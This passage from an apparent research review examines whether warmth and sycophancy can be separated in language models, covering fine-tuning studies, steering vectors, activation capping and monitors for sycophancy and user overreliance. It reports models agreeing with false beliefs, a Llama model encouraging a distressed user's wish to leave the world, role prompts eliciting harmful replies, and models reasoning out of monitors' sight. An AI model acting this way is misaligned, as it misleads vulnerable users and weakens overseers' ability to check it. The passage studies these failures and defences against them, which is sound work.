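Separating these explanations would take eight prompts, one for each combination of three choices: the model is a friend or a stranger, the task is to give an opinion or an assessment, and the view is the user's or nobody's. If changing only "friend" to "stranger" lowered agreement when the user held the view, the task could not be the reason. Researchers would then have to add a blunt friend and an agreeable stranger to find out whether the model was responding to the friendship or to the manner it associates with friends.

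## Can warmth be separated from agreement?

A reply can be warm without agreeing. A kind friend might tell the woman with the restaurant plan that she could lose all her savings. In most of the steering experiments so far, warmth and agreement have changed together. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking vector made Llama more sycophantic, and steering Claude away from warm emotions made it less sycophantic but harsher. Models may represent warmth and agreement together, or the researchers' examples and tests may not have separated them.

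### Training models to be warmer

The best-known evidence that warmth and agreement are linked is a training experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to be warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and compared each warm model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

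The warm models made more errors on all four kinds of question. The gap was larger when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that she thinks it is London.

| The user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.8 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

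The warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so sycophantic agreement accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

The researchers also added statements about the user's feelings or her relationship with the model. In this analysis, the gap between warm and original models was 7.4 points for plain questions. It grew to 11.9 when the user said she was sad and shrank to 5.2 when she expressed admiration or deference toward the model. Expressions of closeness made no significant difference. This is one of the few experiments that vary a stated relationship, and it provides no evidence that warmth training makes a model err more for a user who feels close to it.

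Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Across the test conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. Asking for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it also raised error rates, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

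It is less clear what else the models learned along with warmth. The researchers tracked warmth with a score described in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The score uses the small model GPT-2 to compare the probability of a text after the words "The friend said" with its probability after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer. But a text can score high because it resembles the way friends talk, and friends may agree with each other more than strangers do. GPT-4o's rewrites could have added some of that agreement to the training data even if they kept the facts.

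### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this result in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They argue that training a model on casual conversations may make it worse at exam-like questions, whatever the tone of the replies. Comparing it with a model trained on cold replies could hide this damage, because short, direct answers might improve accuracy. They therefore trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, keeping the original replies.

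The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points after training on the original replies and, after the slash, on the warm ones.

| Model | Common misconceptions | Trivia | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

On average, the original replies cost 6.3 points and the warm ones 5.9. In these models, warmth explains almost none of the lost accuracy.

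The two studies asked their questions differently, however. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for the tests on misconceptions and medicine, which gives a model little opportunity to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues had their models write out answers, and on a separate multiple-choice test of knowledge they too found a clear loss of accuracy in only one of five models. On trivia questions, which required written answers in both studies, the warm replies did more damage than the original ones in Llama and Qwen, and less in DeepSeek.

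The reply also provides little evidence about agreement, because the three models avoided the sycophantic answer in only about 4 to 6 percent of cases on Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test before any training, which left little room for sycophancy to increase. The extra 4 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found when users stated a false belief could be real even if warmth did not otherwise affect accuracy.

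A further experiment in the same paper gives some support to the view that warmth is a problem when a model applies it everywhere. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies. One set was always warm, while the other had a tone suited to the task, such as firm for users with false beliefs and warm for users who needed emotional support. Training models on either set left their accuracy mostly intact. The researchers also measured honesty by checking whether a model's statements under pressure contradicted those it made otherwise.

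| Model | Honesty before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The user prompts were the same in both sets, so the differences between the last two columns come from the replies. But a firm reply to a false belief probably differs from a warm one in content as well as tone, so the second set may have taught the models to disagree. In the experiment with the 15,870 conversations, all three models were more honest after training on warm replies than after training on the original ones.

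Shi and colleagues also compared eight system prompts. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere lowered its accuracy on trivia from 73.2 to 62.0 percent, while telling it to reserve empathy for emotional content gave the best trivia score of all eight prompts. Telling Llama to be warm everywhere halved its score in medical reasoning but raised its accuracy in mathematics from 39.0 to 64.6 percent, perhaps because the long prompt encouraged it to reason. Even under the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini was sycophantic in 89.0 percent of cases and Llama in 77.2 percent.

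A caring reply can also be wrong without agreeing with the user. When Shi and colleagues wrapped medical questions in emotional language, the untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 percent, partly because the model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Some of the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found on questions that contained no false belief may have had a similar cause.

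### The same warmth with two conclusions

Whatever training does, a warm reply does not have to agree. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, showed this with 50 pairs of replies to people who had asked for advice or support. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote both replies in each pair to a template:

A = warm opening + reasoning + the conclusion that the evidence supports

B = the same opening + the same reasoning + agreement with the user

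In one case, a parent won't let the grandparents hold a newborn because they refused flu shots, but gives priority to relatives who tried to get vaccinated. Both replies acknowledge that protecting a newborn during flu season is stressful. Reply A recommends one rule for everyone and suggests that the grandparents visit in masks. Reply B calls the grandparents selfish and the parent "incredible".

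An automated judge that scores sycophancy separately from empathy flagged none of the A replies as sycophantic and 48 of the 50 B replies. A scorer from an older benchmark, ELEPHANT, counts validating the user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy, and it flagged all 50 A replies and 48 B replies. A researcher who relied on that scorer would conclude that warmth and sycophancy always go together, because it counts warmth as evidence of sycophancy.

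In another test, GPT-5.6-Luna answered the same 50 people in different styles. Among replies that reached the supported conclusion, the judge flagged 3 of the 50 warm ones and 5 of the 50 cold ones as sycophantic, so coldness did not reduce sycophancy when the conclusion was the same.

The pairs are less useful for isolating agreement because the B replies also praise the user, and models represent praise and agreement along separate directions. To build a steering vector from such pairs, researchers would have to keep the amount of praise equal in the A and B replies. Subtracting the average activation over A replies from the average over B replies would then largely cancel the shared warmth.

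People who read a conversation may not clearly separate warmth from agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), participants read exchanges between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. How sycophantic a chatbot seemed was consistently linked to how empathetic it seemed. A chatbot that disagrees may therefore seem less caring, even if its manner is the same. But the scale also counts flattery and enthusiasm as signs of sycophancy, so the link may not come from agreement alone.

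### What prompts can do in current models

A model that can write both replies on request may still choose the wrong one under pressure. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and often pushed for a preferred answer. They used 390 scenarios to count sycophantic conversations and another 110 to count validation failures, in which the model ignored or distorted what the user had shared or overrode her choices.

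With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic, but seven of the eight rarely failed at validation. A prompt that put accuracy first made all eight much less sycophantic and raised validation failures in all eight, significantly in five. The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked the model to hold its position and also to respond warmly to what the user had shared. These are the failure rates in percent for two of the four models they tried it on:

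| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

Across the four models, the combined prompt cut sycophancy by 49 to 70 percent without raising validation failures. The accuracy prompt reduced it further, by 5 to 18 points. The researchers tuned the combined prompt by hand against the same rules that the judge applies, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, these models can evidently become much less agreeable without becoming colder.

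A friendly setting doesn't always produce agreement either. Buchan's casual prompt made Llama-3-8B agree with both sides on cats and dogs, but on vegetarianism the model agreed with one side in 85 percent of trials and never with the other. The friendly role was constant, so the difference must come from how the model treats the two positions.

### Steering warmth and agreement together

None of this shows whether warmth and agreement are separate inside a model. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tried to steer them in opposite directions in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023. Its motivating example was a therapy chatbot that should be considerate without agreeing to everything.

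They measured both traits with pairs of answers labeled A and B. In the sycophancy test, one answer matched the user's stated opinion. In the warmth test, one answer was very warm and the other very cold, both to the same prompt. Other language models wrote the warmth test's answers, with instructions to keep the facts, the recommendation and the degree of agreement the same. The table shows how often Llama preferred the sycophantic and the warm answers, in percent.

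| Steering | Sycophantic answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by adding in new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting the new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy alone lowered warmth by 35 points. Adding the warmth vector restored only 3.5 of those points, and the researchers' own methods restored about 16. Warmth stayed well below its starting level in every version that reduced sycophancy.

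The effect was lopsided, since adding warmth by itself did not increase sycophancy. Steering Claude toward warm emotions did. One reason for the difference may be that these warmth examples kept agreement constant, so the vector was less likely to capture agreement too. But the vector was also weak, raising warmth by only 4.5 points. Every score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that each test used 200 pairs, so 4.5 points would be nine pairs.

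A model that chose at random would score 50 on both tests. After steering, Llama's sycophancy score was close to 50, which could mean that it now judged the opinions on their merits or that it had stopped distinguishing the answers. Its warmth score recovered from 26.5, a clear preference for cold replies, to 43.0, but this could likewise reflect more random choices rather than more warmth. The researchers give an example of written output in which a user who feels down wants to eat ice cream. With more warmth and less sycophancy, Llama was understanding but mentioned the drawbacks and suggested healthier alternatives. Ratings of many such replies would be better evidence than choices between lettered answers.

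### Why overlapping directions are hard to steer

When two directions overlap, moving an activation along one also changes its projection on the other. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the agreement direction is u₁ = (1, 0) and the warmth direction is u₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. The amount of agreement in an activation x is its projection on u₁, x·u₁, and the amount of warmth is its projection on u₂, x·u₂. The activation starts at (0, 0), and we want to bring agreement to −1 and warmth to +1.

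Setting agreement first moves the activation to (−1, 0), where warmth is −0.8. Raising warmth to 1 then requires adding 1.8u₂, which is (1.44, 1.08), and moves the activation to (0.44, 1.08). Warmth is now correct, but agreement is 0.44, higher than it was before either step.

Adding both vectors at once gives −u₁ + u₂ = (−0.2, 0.6). This avoids the problem of order, but the two vectors mostly cancel. Only (−1, 3) meets both targets.

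| Method | End point | Agreement | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set agreement, then warmth | (0.44, 1.08) | 0.44 | 1 |
| Add −u₁ + u₂ | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Meet both targets | (−1, 3) | −1 | 1 |

The point (−1, 3) is five times (−0.2, 0.6), so plain addition goes in the right direction but stops a fifth of the way there. For these targets, if the cosine similarity of the two directions is c, the push has to be 1/(1 − c) times as strong, which is 2 times for a similarity of 0.5 and 20 times for 0.95. Pushes that strong can disturb the model, so a target that is mathematically reachable may be unusable in practice.

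Ogasawara and colleagues found the same problem with order in other pairs of traits, such as seeking power and cooperating with other AI systems, whose vectors had a similarity of 0.87. When they set one trait and then another, the first trait depended much more on the strength of the second than the second did on the strength of the first.

### Where the improvement comes from

Their solution is to describe each activation by how much of each steering vector it contains:

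x = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

Here r is the part of x at right angles to both vectors, and z₁ and z₂ are the new coordinates. Changing z₂ doesn't change z₁, so the order of the steps no longer matters. The researchers call this orthogonal steering because the two traits are now separate axes.

But the axes are separate only in the new coordinates. Raising z₂ by 1 still adds u₂ to the activation, and u₂ still overlaps with agreement. In the example, setting z₁ to −1 and z₂ to 1 gives −u₁ + u₂ = (−0.2, 0.6), the same point that plain addition reached, so the projections are still −0.2 and 0.2. Reaching (−1, 3) would require setting z₁ to −5 and z₂ to 5.

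If the two methods add the same amounts, they therefore produce identical activations. But adding in the new coordinates gave a warmth score of 42.0 and plain addition gave 30.0, so either the amounts differed or the code did something the equations do not describe. Different amounts are plausible, because the researchers rescale each vector to the range of strengths over which it works best, and that range may have changed with the coordinates.

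The version that scored 43.0 sets the coordinates instead of adding to them. It moves each activation to the values typical of warm and of non-sycophantic examples, so activations already close to those values move less. This avoids pushing some activations too far and others not far enough, but it scored only one point higher than adding to the coordinates did. The improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from using better strengths for the same two vectors. Researchers could check this by trying plain addition with many combinations of strengths. If one of them also reached 51.5 and 43.0, the new coordinates would be convenient but would not separate warmth from agreement.

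The method's advantage is also uncertain in other models. On Qwen3-8B, with trait pairs that did not include warmth, the method gave a wider range of control than plain addition when the second trait was low, but a narrower range when that trait was high.

### Why some warmth is still missing

Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the remaining loss of warmth to overlap that their transformation cannot remove. They note that sycophantic and cold examples remain close together even in the new coordinates. This explanation is puzzling. If the two are close together, moving the model away from sycophantic examples should also move it away from cold ones and make it warmer, but it made the model colder.

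They also found almost no examples in the region that should be warm and not sycophantic, although the warmth data should fill it. In 503 of the 1,000 sets of replies, the correct response was to contradict the user's belief. GPT-6 Astra reviewed them and found no reply, at any level of warmth, that endorsed the belief. The sycophancy vector evidently does not place these warm corrections in the non-sycophantic region.

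This may be because the researchers built the vector from questions in which users state opinions about research on language, while many of the warm replies correct facts. Baez and colleagues found that opinion and factual sycophancy had nearly unrelated directions in a later Llama model. If the same is true of Llama 2, a warm factual correction would not score as the opposite of sycophancy on this vector.

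The warmth vector may partly represent length, because the very warm reply was longer than the very cold one in 79.5 percent of the sets, by an average of about 8 words. Extreme coldness also included contempt. Steering Llama away from sycophancy could make blunt replies more likely, and contemptuous replies might then become more likely because they are blunt. Comparing warm replies with neutral ones would better test what a developer wants to know.

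### Steering toward a skeptic

Another approach is to steer with role vectors instead of a sycophancy vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested this on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, using vectors from a public library of roles. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activation while it plays a role and its average activation as the default assistant. The role-play was not selected for sycophancy, although the researchers used sycophancy questions to decide how strongly to steer.

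The test gave each model a philosophical question, the user's opinion and two possible answers. The measure was

s = log p(the user's answer) − log p(the other answer)

On average, steering toward a Skeptic, a Devil's Advocate or a Judge lowered s 68 percent as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma, and 98 percent as much in Qwen. The Gemma figure is more convincing because random vectors of the same strength had almost no effect there. In Qwen, random vectors lowered s a third to a half as much as the roles did, so part of the 98 percent may reflect disruption to the model.

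When steered toward the Skeptic or the Judge, Qwen still gave the correct answer on all 16 factual claims in a small test. Half of the claims were true, so the steering did not make it reject everything.

The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. However, a small overlap with the sycophancy vector does not imply a small overlap with warmth, and the study reports no measure of warmth. It is therefore unclear whether the role vectors reduce agreement without the loss of warmth that Ogasawara and colleagues found. Skeptics and judges are not usually thought of as friendly, so these vectors could easily make a model colder.

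The sample replies suggest that steering changes at least the model's manner. When a user wrote as the philosopher John Locke, the unsteered Gemma called it "an honor" to converse with him and agreed with his view. Steered toward the Skeptic, it wrote that it "must respectfully disagree". The steered reply was still polite but no longer flattering. In this example, the vector changed how Gemma wrote without changing which of the two answers it chose.

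The researchers also tried the agreeable-sounding roles of Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator. In Gemma, steering toward these roles raised sycophancy only slightly and inconsistently. This is some evidence that a character can be friendly without being sycophantic, although a peacekeeper may be tactful rather than friendly. Qwen's results are harder to interpret because it was already sycophantic in 84 percent of cases, and some of the steering made it repeat itself.

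Researchers could test how the roles affect warmth by steering a model toward each one in Pulipaka and colleagues' conversations and scoring both sycophancy and validation. They could also measure each role's overlap with a warmth vector built from replies of equal length. A role that combines warmth with honest disagreement might work better. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of this combination, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Subtracting a vector for a therapist who agrees with a client from one for a therapist who disagrees would aim more directly at what the woman with the restaurant plan needs.

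## Monitoring the relationship during a conversation

Steering an assistant all the time affects every reply, including the ones that need no correction. A monitor would let developers step in only when a conversation goes wrong. At each turn t, it would average the activations over the reply to get h_t, then project the result onto a chosen direction d of length 1:

s_t = h_t · d

A monitor would track this value from turn to turn and act when the value crossed a threshold, for example by alerting a person, changing the prompt or editing the activations.

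For example, dividing the closeness vector (3, 1) from the first section by its length gives a direction of about (0.95, 0.32). The average conversation between strangers scores 1.3 along this direction and the average between friends scores 4.4, so a developer might set the threshold halfway, at 2.8. If three successive replies have the activations (1, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 1), they score 1.6, 2.5 and 4.1, and the monitor raises an alarm at the third.

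This closeness monitor is hypothetical. Existing monitors track related things, such as the character the model is playing, how sycophantic its replies are, or what the user writes.

### The Assistant Axis

The most developed example dates from January 2026. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from the other characters it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five system prompts. After another language model had filtered out replies that did not fit the role, the researchers averaged the activations for each character. They did the same for each model's replies as itself, and defined the axis as

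v = mean(assistant) − mean(characters)

The researchers also applied principal component analysis to the character vectors alone. The direction along which the characters varied most was close to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Inside these models, characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant. Consultants and reviewers lie toward the assistant's end, while bards and ghosts lie toward the other. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and steered it away from the assistant's end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience.

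The researchers then tracked the models' positions on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. The models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user.

A numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A reply's position therefore depends mainly on what the user has just written. Technical questions and requests for checklists kept the models near the assistant's end of the axis. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a particular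 author's voice moved them away from it.

The axis measures the model's persona, not its relationship with the user. A request for an ironic poem and a confession of loneliness can both lower the value, but only the confession is evidence of closeness. Closeness also builds over many messages. If the woman with the restaurant plan asked for a spreadsheet formula, the assistant would probably return to its usual position on the axis, but she would still consider it her closest friend.

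A low value doesn't necessarily indicate harm either. In another experiment, Qwen first played a character and then received a harmful request. It complied more often the further it had moved from the assistant's end, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52 across the models). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

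### Activation capping

To keep a model near its usual persona, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for its position on the axis. With v scaled to length 1, the rule is

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

This works like the reset of the "loving" direction in the section on emotional disclosure, but it acts only when the position h·v is below τ. For example, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, the activation (2, 5) becomes (3, 5), while (4, 5) does not change.

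The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions of 912,000 replies. This was roughly the average for the model's replies as itself, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary replies at some point too. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to go along with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. With a cut of that size, a model that gave harmful replies 70 percent of the time would still give them about 28 percent of the time. The researchers also used these tests to choose the layers and the cap,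 so results on new tests may be somewhat worse.

Their case studies deal more directly with relationships. In one, a simulated user became attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first, but later told the user "I've never interacted with anyone like you before" and eventually encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama remained supportive, suggested contact with other people and recognized signs of serious distress. In another case, Qwen uncritically endorsed a user's delusions about AI consciousness, and capping made its replies more measured.

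These are single conversations, and the replayed messages stayed the same even when the model's replies changed. The larger tests did not measure sycophantic agreement, so it is unclear how often capping would lead an assistant to point out the restaurant's risk. An assistant can also approve a bad plan without leaving its usual persona.

### Monitoring traits and sycophancy

Chen, Arditi and colleagues began this kind of trait monitoring in 2025 when they introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. According to Lu and colleagues, the original work covered traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and used the vectors to detect character changes caused by further training. A developer could also project each reply in a conversation onto the sycophancy vector to track the model's stance, whatever its relationship with the user.

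A vector built from two extremes may measure the degrees between them poorly. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain et al., 2026) therefore uses seven levels of sycophancy. A model wrote a neutral reply, then rewrote it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. The researchers ran the replies through Llama 3.1 8B and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. To find the features that track sycophancy, they kept those whose average activation never fell from one level to the next between neutral and most sycophantic. For example, a feature with averages of 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 would be excluded because of the drop from 0.8 to 0.3. They selected features for the opposite behavior in the same way.

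A simple classifier using these features distinguished the most sycophantic, neutral and least sycophantic replies with 98.3 percent accuracy. It did at least as well on three sets of scenarios from other domains. A classifier without this selection matched it on the original data but reached only 90 to 97 percent on the new scenarios.

Two Gemini models acting as judges scored only 54 to 64 percent on the original data, but this comparison may be unfair to them. The correct answer was the level of sycophancy the model had been told to use, and the replies meant to be neutral were separately rated 6.0 on a scale from −10 to 10, which is fairly sycophantic. A judge that called such a reply sycophantic would have been marked wrong. The most sycophantic replies were also extreme, much less subtle than telling a user to trust her instincts, and some of the selected features respond to formal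 titles or grandiose claims of power.

Probes for a model's behavior can lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, as probes for user attributes did. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the best AUROC for each property.

| Property | Data like the training data | Other data |
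|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 in a similar format, 0.706 in role-play |
| High-stakes situation | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The sycophancy probes may partly detect agreement, which Bajwa and Poesio say they did not check. In 29 percent of the non-sycophantic training examples, the model agreed with a user who was right. A probe that detected only agreement would score every sycophantic reply above the 71 percent of non-sycophantic replies that contradict the user and tie with the other 29 percent, giving an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The score of 0.976 is well above this, but the score of 0.879 on arithmetic questions is only slightly above it, assuming a similar share of genuine agreement there. A monitor that used an agreement-only probe would raise a false alarm whenever the assistant confirmed something the user had right.

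The best probe for detecting a property was not the best direction for steering it, and the best layers for the two tasks often differed. For sycophancy, the researchers detected it at layer 19 and steered it at layers 6 to 10. A developer may therefore need one direction to detect a problem and another to correct the reply.

If a monitor raises an alarm only at the end of a reply, the user may already have read the reply. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to predict sycophancy from the first 5 to 10 percent of a reply. They trained a small network to summarize the activations so far in 128 numbers, so that a second network could use those numbers to predict the next summary. They tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in conversations where users repeatedly pushed back. With sycophancy labels added to the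 training, the summaries predicted the outcome better than ordinary probes did. Without labels, they were less accurate but still better than chance. A classifier that uses only the opening words would be a useful comparison.

### Showing the readings to the user

A monitor could also show its readings to the user, as the dashboard of user attributes did. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a display of the model's own traits. Eighty people wrote system prompts for an emotional-support chatbot. The software projected the activation at the end of each prompt onto persona vectors for eight traits, including empathy and sycophancy. About half the participants saw the results in a circular chart before chatting.

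Participants' expectations differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 trait labels the researchers could analyze. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. Inaccurate scores may explain some of the difference, because the sycophancy score only moderately followed the level of sycophancy requested in test prompts.

The chart did not change how people designed their chatbots. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, compared with 1.58 in the control group, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar traits. People who saw the chart were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior, but they rated it as very helpful and wanted to use it again.

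They also trusted their chatbots more at the end, averaging 5.60 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.13. This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because their trust was already slightly higher before the chart appeared, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. If the chart did raise trust, that is a reason for caution, because people would be trusting the chatbot more without being better able to predict it.

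The chart was a forecast based on the system prompt and did not follow the conversation. A live display of closeness might affect people differently. A lonely user might try to raise the number.

### Detecting risk from the transcript

A monitor can also work from the text alone. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They defined 14 user behaviors related to emotional overreliance, such as a user letting the AI decide whether their feelings are justified or saying that only the AI can meet their needs. They separately recorded harms linked to the relationship, such as distress or dependency.

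At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 72 conversations (63 percent), but in only 9.8 percent of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 conversations, so at least 60 of the 72 showed reliance without visible harm. According to the researchers' paraphrase, one user who relied on the AI's advice about her boyfriend told it she would hold it responsible if the couple broke up and everything went badly.

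These behaviors are more informative about the relationship than the Assistant Axis is, because they concern how the user treats this particular AI. But they cover only the user's side, and only what the user writes. Monitoring them would easily identify the woman who calls the assistant her closest friend, but could easily miss someone who depends on it just as much and never mentions it.

Three open-weight language models, given instructions and sometimes a few examples, detected 12 of the 14 behaviors well enough to meet the researchers' standard. They missed the two rarest, which occurred five times and once. Treating the AI as a genuine companion appeared in 58 conversations, more than any other behavior, and was the hardest of the 12 to detect.

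The test sets contained one positive example for every four negatives. In the conversations, claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs appeared in 16 of 12,726 user messages, or about one in 800. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results do not show how many alarms would be correct when positive examples are this rare.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that 1 percent of conversations are of concern. A monitor catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, the result would be:

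| | Of concern | Not of concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are correct. On a test set in which one conversation in five is of concern, about 83 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Catching all 100 conversations of concern would raise the 16 percent only to 17. Reducing the share of other conversations wrongly flagged from 5 to 0.5 percent would raise it to 66.

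Checking every reply makes false alarms more likely. If each reply in an ordinary conversation had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, 64 percent of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one false alarm. Errors within a conversation are usually correlated, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a monitor that acts on a single flag would still interrupt many users for no reason.

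False alarms matter less when the response is mild. Nguyen and colleagues suggest acting on recurring patterns and matching the response to the behavior. For example, if a user keeps deferring to the AI, it could ask for the user's own view before giving a recommendation. The researchers would require stronger evidence for more intrusive measures, because interrupting a relationship that someone finds supportive can do harm. In the restaurant case, the assistant could ask how the woman would pay her rent if the business failed, which would be a sensible question even if the alarm were false.

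### What activations could add

Reading transcripts is simpler than reading activations, but a transcript may not show why a model answered as it did. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model softened its advice because it had detected that the user was lonely, its written reasoning might not mention loneliness.

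For this reason, Anthropic considers monitors that read activations increasingly urgent, and it already runs some in production. These monitors build on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic's main concern is misconduct such as cyberattacks and attempts to hide forbidden actions. A monitor for closeness would be harder to validate, because investigators can often establish afterward whether a model did such things, but no log records how close a model judged a user to be.

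Activation and transcript monitors could be used to check each other. If both had the error rates in the table and their errors were independent, alarms raised by both would be right 78 percent of the time and would still catch 90 percent of the conversations of concern. In practice their errors would overlap, because both monitors depend on the same conversation.

### Keeping a record outside the model

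Developers could also store an explicit description of the relationship instead of looking for one in the activations. Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*, built such a record in order to make a chatbot treat familiar users differently from strangers. For each user, it holds past messages, estimated preferences, shared references, a count of turns d and a trust score τ between 0 and 1. Each message raises the trust score by 0.04e, up to the maximum of 1, where

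e = 0.7 · min(length/30, 1) + 0.3 · (1 if the message mentions a shared reference, otherwise 0)

Length is the number of tokens in the message. The software then calculates how much extra attention the user receives:

g = τ(1 − e^(−d/12))

In this second formula, e is the constant 2.718 (rounded). A user with 40 turns and a trust score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.77, while one with 4 turns and a score of 0.1 gets 0.03. Every user receives a basic level of service regardless of weight.

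A developer can read and correct these numbers directly, unlike an estimate spread across thousands of activations. But the numbers can still measure the wrong thing. A message of 30 tokens without a shared reference adds 0.028 to the trust score, so a user who sent 36 such complaints would reach the maximum. The score never falls, even if the user stays away for months. Cochinescu states that the score is not psychological trust, and he tested the system on constructed relationships rather than real users.

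The record also doesn't show what the model encodes about the relationship. A model could have "trust: 0.2" in its prompt and still respond to an affectionate message as a close friend would. Adding the record to the prompt can also change the model's behavior, as the memory profiles in Jain and colleagues' experiment may have done. A developer who only wanted to monitor the relationship could avoid this by keeping the record out of the prompt.

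### The privacy cost

A monitor for closeness has to examine the conversations in which people are most open. It also produces new information about them, such as a stored score that labels a user as lonely or dependent on the assistant when she has never said so. The label could be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could become surveillance, especially if companies keep such signals as lasting profiles or reuse them for personalization or engagement. For example, a company could use an attachment score to find the customers least likely to cancel a subscription.

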